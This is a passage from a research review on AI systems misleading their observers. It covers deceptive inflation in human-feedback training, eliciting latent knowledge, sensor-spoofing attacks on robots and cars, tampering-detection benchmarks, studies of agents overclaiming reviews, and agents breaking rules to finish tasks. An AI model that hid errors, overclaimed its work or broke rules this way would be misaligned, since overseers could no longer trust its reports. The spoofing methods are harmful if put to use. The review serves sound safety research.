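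The other remedy, from Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A cleaning robot that saw a mess before it closed its eyes still estimates that the mess is there, so it gains nothing by closing them. Everitt and colleagues found that this works if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and the agent plans as if its model of the world will stay the same. Without the last condition, the agent may have a reason to protect its model from updates. Belief-based reward does not correct perception errors. If the robot never noticed the mess, both its belief and its reward will be wrong.

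### When the observer is a person

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare two runs of a system and choose the better one. Training then fits a reward function to their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where raters see only part of each run. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The standard method treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to produce runs that look good to the raters.

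Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the rater judges it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, counting zero for runs the rater does not overestimate, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J = E^+-E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a reference policy, which in their theorem is a truly optimal one:

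- Deceptive inflation means that both $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher. The policy makes the rater overestimate it more, and it looks better overall.
- Overjustification means that both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower. The rater underestimates the policy less, but the work itself is worse. An example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

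The theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose a policy looks best to the rater but is not truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it, and the right side must be larger too. That requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. A higher $E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

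### An assistant that hides its errors

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. It can attempt a difficult installation with normal logging, attempt it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. The values below are invented:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | Success message | 4 |
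| It failed and the error was visible | Error message | −2 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | Nothing | −4 |
| The assistant skipped it | Nothing | 0 |

When the log shows no output from the installation, the rater assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to a hidden failure and the rest to a skipped installation. The rater therefore values such a log at $-4p_{\text{hide}}$, which is higher than the −2 for a visible error whenever $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below one half.

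Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a trusting rater has $p_{\text{hide}}=0.25$, so a silent log looks worth −1. The two ways of attempting the installation then compare as follows:

$$\text{Errors visible: looks like } \tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-2)=1,\quad\text{truly } 1$$

$$\text{Errors hidden: looks like } \tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-1)=1.5,\quad\text{truly } \tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-4)=0$$

Training favours hiding errors because doing so raises the apparent value from 1 to 1.5, even though it lowers the true value from 1 to 0. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3, so $E^+$ also rises, from 0 to 1.5, and the behaviour counts as deceptive inflation. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, which used their own values, the assistant switched between hiding errors and normal logging exactly where their theory predicted.

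A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite fault, overjustification. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.9. Skipping the installation is best, at 0, but its silent log makes it look worth −3.6 to the rater. An attempt with normal logging is worth −1.4 and is rated accordingly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it leaves a visible record. The simulated assistant did the same when the researchers used these two probabilities.

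Building the rater's limited view into the training method helped in part. With a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly, the adjusted method found the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's choices contain no information about how much worse the rater would consider a success in which it did.

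The analysis also leaves out anything the assistant might tell the rater about its own work. If raters could question the assistant and get honest answers, they could fill in what the log omits.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem of training a system to give such answers is called eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem and describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

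To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The owners therefore add a "reporter", which has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. After a theft that fools people watching the video, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes.

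More cameras would reduce the number of convincing thefts, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a system that can carry out complex enough plans might defeat every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Another proposal is to have one person stage thefts that would fool other people, then provide the correct answers for training. A model that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that simulates a much more thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could devise, might get them right and still miss tricks beyond human understanding.

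Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) used causal influence diagrams to turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's model, even when it is false.

They considered training that rewards an agent for matching an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. Even with perfect feedback during training, the training method may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the method does not favor any one of the agents that perform equally well. The argument is similar to that of the no-free-lunch theorem, but with two agents that produce the same answers instead of two worlds that produce the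 same data.

The second result shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal computations as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, the problem could be even harder.

### Whether trained systems act on the incentive

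These arguments identify behaviour that would score well, but a trained system may never discover that behaviour or may not tend towards it. Alex Turner made the best-known case for this doubt in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the reinforcement learning methods he discusses, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize control of the button.

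Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who pursue genetic fitness above all. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors. A robot that valued clean floors would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change its goals and leave the floors dirty.

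Turner accepts that an agent designed to maximise reward would take control of its reward, as Ring and Orseau argue, but he doubts that real training produces such agents. His essay covers methods that adjust behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world, and he had not yet analysed systems that start as language models. Those systems have already learned from text what reward is, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

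A system can learn to mislead its observer even if Turner is right about its goals. If a cleaning robot happens to block its camera during training and receives a high score, training will strengthen that behavior. Turner considers a similar case where a system presses its reward button by accident, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the system can model the consequences of pressing it. Designers can restrict access to a button, but a robot always has access to its own camera, and an assistant that writes its own reports can always leave something out.

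Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested the question directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the model's grader wanted and what its users or developers wanted. If the copies behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader were the cause. The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On several tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often. Late versions broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader valued completing the task more than honesty.

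The test measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, whether or not the model values reward for its own sake. It shows that training can produce a system that acts on the incentive, but the result comes from one training run without the safety training a released model would receive.

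## Experiments with false or degraded sensor input

An agent with no incentive to mislead anyone can still break its safety rules if its sensors give it false information. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in safe reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots to stay within a cost limit, then made small changes to what the robots observed. The simulator still calculated the cost from the true state, so the researchers could count every violation, including any that the altered observations concealed.

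### Why the best safe policy is fragile

The best safe policy uses its entire cost limit whenever an unsafe policy would earn more reward, as when a car can earn more by speeding.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 5 per run. A cautious policy has a cost of 3, while a reckless one has a cost of 25 but earns more reward. The agent may choose between them at random at the start of each run. If it chooses the reckless policy once in every 11 runs, its average cost is

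$$\frac{10\times 3+1\times 25}{11}=5$$

This mixture stays within the limit and earns more than the cautious policy, so the cautious policy can't be the best safe one. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of its limit unused.

When false observations push such a policy over its cost limit, its reward may rise, and an operator who watched only the reward would see an improvement. The best safe policy, by definition, earns the most reward possible within the limit, so if false observations lead an agent to earn more than that, it must be exceeding the limit.

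Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If one observation changes, the expected cost from that point on rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the observation, and $L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities can respond to a change, so a smooth policy has a low $L$. $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p_s$ is the highest probability that any available action leads directly to an unsafe state. Staying away from unsafe states lowers $p_s$.

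A second bound covers changes throughout a run, but it is usually too loose to serve as a guarantee. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Yet if the changes can shift the policy's action probabilities by half a percentage point, the bound allows an increase of nearly 300.

### Costs before and after

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot called an ant, each with two tasks. In the run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle, part of which lies outside the safe region. The table gives average costs per trial. The altered-input columns show the worst result among three kinds of alteration. Robust training means the agent practised on altered observations.

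| Task | Cost, normal input | Cost, altered input | Cost, altered input, after robust training | Reward on normal input, before and after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 561, 498 |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 346, 226 |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 703, 596 |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 447, 275 |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 707, 358 |
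| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 187, 123 |

In the car's run task, the reward rose from 561 to 625 while the cost rose from 0.2 to 184. Reward also rose in both of the ant's tasks. In the drone's circle task, however, two of the three alterations cut the reward from 707 to 153 or less, a drop that an operator would probably notice.

Robust training greatly reduced the safety cost under altered input, but it also reduced the reward on normal input by between 11% and 49%. Training on random noise was a poor substitute. In the run task, a car trained that way still had a safety cost of 184 under the strongest alterations, as high as a car with no such training. A test with random noise can therefore miss a serious weakness. Safety costs measured under deliberately harmful alterations are also poor estimates of those under ordinary sensor noise.

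### A retest in 2026

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested four of the controllers that Liu and colleagues had released, plus one for a simulated driving task. They altered the input without access to the controllers' internals. At the largest alteration reported for each task, the average cost rose from at most 1.1 to between 55 and 257 in the four robot tasks, and from 0.01 to 11.9 in the driving task. The driving reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7.

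Total cost per run can understate the harm done by altered input. As the alterations to the circling drone's input grew, its cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26, but the share of runs that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%. Shorter runs left less time for violations, so beyond a certain point the total cost per run fell. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting cost together with reward and early endings.

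They also retested the robust controllers, with mixed results. In the car's circle task, the ordinary controller had a cost of 97, and the two versions trained on harmful alterations had costs of about 65 and 67. In the drone's run task, the same kind of training raised the cost from 66 to 108 in one version and 210 in the other. A method that instead penalises a policy for reacting strongly to altered input worked better. Its best version had a cost of 0.8 in the car's circle task and zero in the drone's run task, although the drone earned only about half its usual reward.

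Liu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, measuring a cost of about 90 for that version in the car's circle task. The two studies used different kinds of alteration, and those in the retest were two to four times as large as those used to train the robust controllers. The retest also used only one trained copy of each controller. Neither result settles which method is better, but protection against one set of alterations clearly does not always extend to another.

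Caution helped in one task, the run task, where controllers trained with another method drove the car more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations under small and medium alterations. Under the largest, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster controller. This fits the theory, since a slower car can speed up somewhat before it breaks the speed limit.

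Fan and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. With altered input, it left the track in 17 of 19 segments. It never left the track in 20 segments with normal input or in 5 with random changes of the same size. The researchers altered the processed camera data inside the computer, so the test shows what false data can do to a physical robot but not how easily someone could produce it by deceiving the camera.

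### Certifying safety in advance

Testing can find harmful alterations but can't rule out worse ones. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presents a method for guaranteeing safety within limits. The agent has one network that estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image and another that chooses an action based on those positions. The certificate gives a size up to which no image alteration can lead the agent into an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

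To find that size, the algorithm starts with a small alteration and works out every action the alteration could cause the agent to choose at each step. It simulates the results of each action, producing a tree of possible futures. If every future is safe, the algorithm tries a larger alteration, and it stops when it finds a future that contains an unsafe state. The algorithm may include actions that no real alteration could cause, so it can underestimate, but not overestimate, how large an alteration the agent tolerates.

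Wu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated driving scenarios, over horizons of 5, 10 or 15 steps. Neither ordinary training nor a standard form of robust training produced agents with meaningful certificates. Training the whole agent against altered images, with extra training to keep the position estimates accurate, gave the best balance of reward and certified safety.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the same action in the same state always has the same result, the algorithm can simulate any action from any state, and the true state is available during training. The training covered changes of at most about 1% of the brightness range in each pixel, far smaller than the loss of an entire pedestrian from view. *TCRL* (2026) relaxes a different restriction by training agents against alterations that are linked from one step to the next. It uses an estimate of the worst-case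 cost instead of a simulated attacker.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Spoofing it with false pulses can hide real objects or create phantom ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested such attacks on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security symposium in 2025). Spoofing hid a pedestrian from the car's object detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

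Some newer lidars vary the spacing of their pulses to help them recognise their own reflections. A stronger form of spoofing against one of these lidars at 60 km/h worked every time at distances above 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure is hard to attribute to the spoofing, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without spoofing.

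No driving software controlled the car in the high-speed tests, but Sato and colleagues ran separate trials with a vehicle that used open-source driving software. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle crashed into an inflatable car that spoofing had hidden from its sensors. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Commercial driverless cars may have safeguards that the open-source software lacks.

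The recommended countermeasures include stronger pulse recognition, checks for the unusual pattern that a flooded lidar produces, and slowing down when the sensor is unreliable. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to recover the hidden objects. A lidar normally keeps only the strongest reflection in each direction, but their method uses the full signal from several receivers operating at the same time. Light from an outside source produces the same pattern in all of them, while real reflections differ according to what each beam hits.

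Although the researchers had trained the method only on synthetic data, it recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving in the driving test. The method needs access to raw signals that most lidars do not provide.

### Cameras

Stickers on a road sign can stop an image-recognition model from detecting it, and fake signs can cause false detections. Earlier studies had tested these attacks mainly on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial vehicle models. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle (6.7%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But at least one sign-recognition function failed every time, so the low average doesn't show that a particular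 car can resist these attacks.

One likely reason for the difference is memory. Once these commercial systems detect a sign, they remember it until the car passes it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the system could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such opportunities, the attack succeeds 90% of the time at each, and the outcomes are independent. The sign then stays hidden throughout with probability

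$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time. But the same memory makes false signs more dangerous. If a false sign has a 10% chance of registering at each of the 20 opportunities, it will register at least once with probability 0.88, and the system will then remember it.

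### Satellite navigation

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and civilian receivers cannot easily tell real ones from imitations. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on smartphones. In one, a driver followed false directions without noticing and ended up as much as 1 km from the intended destination. In another, 18 phones were much easier to deceive than three phones had been in an earlier test, although the conditions were also harder. False signals can also be accidental. At a navigation conference in 2017, an improperly terminated signal simulator caused phones within about 10 metres to report the wrong date or time.

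Driverless cars usually combine satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors, so a false satellite position should have limited influence. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested one such system from the Chinese company Baidu. Even under the worst false signals they could construct, 71% of results on a real-world recording were off by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take a car off the road.

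In a few cases, however, the error grew to more than 2 metres. The system's position estimate was relatively uncertain at the time, so the system gave the false signal too much weight. The estimate then moved so far from the true position that the outlier check began rejecting correct readings from other sensors. On six recorded drives, with the most favourable conditions chosen in hindsight, spoofing produced an error large enough to put a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91%. Without hindsight, the averages were 84% and 81%. These 2020 results come from recorded data and don't give a success rate for current cars.

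### Perception systems that check themselves

A perception system that can detect its own failure can withhold a false reading, and an agent can respond to the missing reading by slowing down or stopping. Tesla cars, for example, show an alert when their three front cameras are not working properly. Such a check has a missed-failure rate, the share of failures that raise no alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound readings that raise one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the missed-failure rate but increases the false-alarm rate.

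When false readings are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong, and a check misses 10% of wrong readings and raises an alarm on 1% of correct ones. For every 1,000 readings, it will raise an average of about 0.9 true alarms and 10 false alarms. If a car stopped at every alarm, about 92% of its stops would be unnecessary.

A common check compares a position estimate with the agent's own motion. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel sensors do not depend on lidar or satellite signals, so their readings tend to disagree with a false position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to detect position errors caused by lidar with over 90% accuracy. The system then ignores the lidar and navigates by motion sensors until the interference ends. Accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms together,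 so what it means in practice depends on how common failures are. If a tenth of test readings were false, a check that never raised an alarm would also be 90% accurate.

Argo and colleagues describe an experiment in which comparing satellite positions with motion sensor data reliably detected strong spoofing on three phones. But the measured disagreement between the two also rose without spoofing in places where buildings reflected the satellite signals or the signals were weak, and it varied between phone models. A threshold that works for one phone on an open road may therefore cause false alarms for another phone in a city.

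A similar check on two phones had a low false-alarm rate, but the researchers did not test it with spoofed signals. Its missed-failure rate is therefore unknown, and a check that never raised an alarm would have passed the same test. Modern Android phones have no built-in check for spoofing, although app developers can build one from the raw signal data.

Another way to detect false signals is to compare how signals from several satellites vary over time. Real signals take different paths through the air and vary mostly independently, while false signals from a single transmitter rise and fall together. Argo and colleagues consider this more robust than setting thresholds for signal strength, because phone models differ in how they report some strength measurements.

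Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, note that each satellite reading may look plausible while the gap between reported and actual motion slowly widens. Their method therefore tracks the gap over time instead of judging each reading separately.

Comparing readings from several agents can fail when the agents share the same error. In one test, phones pooled their readings to distinguish deliberate jamming of satellite signals from ordinary obstructions. The method detected the jamming but also raised several false alarms. It could also misclassify an ordinary obstruction as jamming when most of the phones lost the signals at the same time, as when several users walk into a building.

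*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines spoofing that shifts every drone in a group by the same amount. The distances between the drones remain correct, so comparing them does not reveal the spoofing. In a simulation with eight drones, giving some of them an independent position reference reduced the others' position error from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

### Who keeps the score

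Fan et al. and Wu et al. judged simulated violations by the true state, as Liu et al. did, so false input could not distort the count. An operator marked each time the physical robot left the track. In the lidar tests, the researchers knew where the pedestrian was standing.

A deployed agent often has to estimate its cost from the same observations that guide its actions. If the false input in the car's run task had also shown a speed below the limit, a cost meter that relied on it would have missed the speeding. The experiments compare true costs with and without false input, so they do not measure how many of the added violations an agent would itself have counted.

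Robust training also needs an accurate score, because it penalises the agent for violations that follow false observations. If those observations also hid the violations, the agent could learn to treat unsafe behaviour as safe. Training in a simulator avoids this problem, but training that continues after deployment may not.

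## Experiments on agents that misreport what they did

In the spoofing experiments, the agents received false information from outside and gained nothing from it. An agent can also produce a false account itself. Researchers saw a simple case in 2017, in a simulated robot that could neither speak nor write.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes using reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and video games. A person compared pairs of short video clips of the agent, and so saw only a small sample of its behavior. To teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, an evaluator made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the figure accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

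Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

This was a basic kind of measurement tampering, since the picture showed a grasp that had not happened. The white lines helped because someone had noticed the trick and could tell what information the picture lacked.

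### Detecting tampering that nobody has noticed

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research looked for ways to catch tampering without a person having to spot it first. They hoped to build detectors on the idea behind eliciting latent knowledge, which is that a model that predicts tampered measurements may represent the tampering internally.

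The researchers built four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden label for the true outcome. They created the mismatches between measurement and outcome either directly or with the help of language models, so no agent tampers with anything.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond | Checks of the list's shine, hardness and printed contents | The diamond is gone, but all three checks give the results a diamond would give |
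| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to reach a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three inquiries | The AI misses the target, but its deception satisfies the auditor |
| Text properties | A passage with conditional editing instructions | Whether the edited passage has three features that one instruction would add | Other instructions add similar features |
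| Function correctness | A program and its test cases | The result of each test | The program passes every test but is wrong |

Each dataset has a trusted and an untrusted part. The trusted part holds simple cases in which the measurements always match the true outcome. In the diamond dataset, the researchers built these cases from 29 types of action that cannot cause tampering. The untrusted part also draws on 76 harder types, where the measurements may be wrong. Of its 20,000 training examples, 40% are "real positives", where all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. Another 10% are "fake positives", where all three are positive but the diamond is gone, so the diamond is missing in one in five of the examples with three positive measurements.

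The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing any true labels from the untrusted part. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. To get a ceiling for comparison, the researchers trained a model on the hidden true labels.

A detector trained only on the trusted part can learn either "the diamond is there" or "all three measurements are positive", as with the hypothetical SmartVault reporter. The untrusted part can help separate the two, because tampering sometimes fools only some of the measurements, so they disagree. One method trains a small classifier to recognise signs of such disagreement in the model's internal representations, then applies it to cases where the measurements agree.

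That method did best on the stories, but was far from perfect. Several simpler methods scored below 0.5 there, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the same method also beat the simple methods, but again fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no method closed much of the gap, and simple methods did better than elaborate ones. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. According to the main text, none came close, but the summary table lists four that did.

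The models also varied in how well they predicted the measurements. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, their scores for predicting whether every measurement would be positive were 0.93 for the diamond, 0.91 for the stories, 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for function correctness. Predicting measurements is a separate task from detecting tampering, but it affects detection because a model that predicts measurements poorly has little knowledge of tampering for a detector to use. Roger and colleagues attribute the poor results for function correctness mainly to weak prediction of both the tests and the true outcome.

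They call the diamond dataset their least realistic and warn that methods that succeed on it may rely on patterns that realistic data lack. The text and function datasets lack cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence of tampering. The approach also requires several measurements that would be accurate without interference. A vault can have three good sensors, but it is hard to name even one such measurement for a task like giving sound long-term advice.

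Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later studied a more general form of this ambiguity in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, where a shortcut and the intended rule always agree in the training data, so the data cannot determine which is correct. They propose learning a set of concepts instead of just one. For the vault, that set could include both "the diamond is there" and "the checks are positive", and someone would still have to choose between them.

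### Reviews that left files unread

Software agents now write long reports on their own work, and researchers can compare these reports with the execution records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, then checked which files the agents had read. The agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that files were left unread.

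The study used five scenarios, each with defects that the researchers had planted:

| Scenario | Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Assess a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | Assess a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready to ship | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission for only the first account |
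| Proof review | Decide whether a set of proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning | Turn a software team's backlog into a plan | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers did not break any tools, withhold any files or put pressure on the agents. Every collection fit within each proprietary model's context window. The prompt asked agents to explain the scope of their review, so they could have disclosed a gap in a single sentence.

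A program measured coverage from the execution record. Its standard was generous, since it counted a file as read if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. Its tools had returned only 57% of the lines, but the program still counted the run as complete. Of all the runs counted as complete, 17.8% had covered less than half of the lines.

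A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each incomplete run's final report alongside the list of files the agent had and had not read. It sorted the reports into three groups:

- Explicit overclaims made up 52.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.
- Omissions made up 27.5%. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unread.
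- Admissions made up 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as the main gap in its account.

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports, counting both overclaims and omissions, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The ranking of the twelve models depends heavily on whether omissions count. Claude Opus 5 ranks best when they do, and all of its misleading reports were explicit overclaims. Grok-4.6 ranks best when only explicit overclaims count, at 9.8%, but it left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs.

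The researchers used planted defects to test whether the missing work mattered. Before the runs, they listed every line needed to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model could find the defect when it saw only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing after they removed the defect. In the main test, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not.

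Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. By admitting the gap, these agents did warn the user against relying on their review.

### More coverage, less disclosure

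Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents would report more accurately if they could share the work. They ran 1,200 more reviews with six of the models. In half of these reviews, the agent had to delegate parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that it starts itself), and in the other half it had to work alone.

Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

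With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the user was less likely to learn that it was. This doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less candid, since the reviews left incomplete with subagents may differ from those left incomplete without them.

The judge labelled each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave 91% of them the same label every time. Most of the disagreements were over whether to label a run an overclaim or an omission. This consistency doesn't rule out a bias that the judge shows every time, and the paper reports no comparison with human readers. Such a bias would not affect the coverage figures, which a program produced.

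The design of the scenarios is a bigger limitation. The researchers developed them mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also found that simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and the rate on ordinary tasks may be much lower.

### Rules that stand in the way of finishing

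Leaving a file unread breaks an instruction, but usually not a safety rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks they can finish only by violating a rule. In one task, an agent is asked to pay out a research grant. The payment needs two signatures but has only one, and the approvers are away and the agent has no way to contact them. The agent can comply with the rule only by stopping and reporting that the work is unfinished.

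The benchmark has 97 such scenarios in seven invented organisations. In one version of each task, the rule appears in an internal document that the instructions point to. In the other, the user states it directly. The researchers ran both versions with and without what they call persistence: instructions to keep going until the task is done, and up to six automated messages telling the agent to continue if it stops early. A program checked the tools' audit logs and the server's final state for violations, so neither the agent's report nor a judge model affected the count.

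Across 12 open-weight models, persistence raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules stated by the user. With persistence, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

The agents had almost always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

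### What the agents wrote after a violation

The same judge sorted the final reports from 178 violations into five types:

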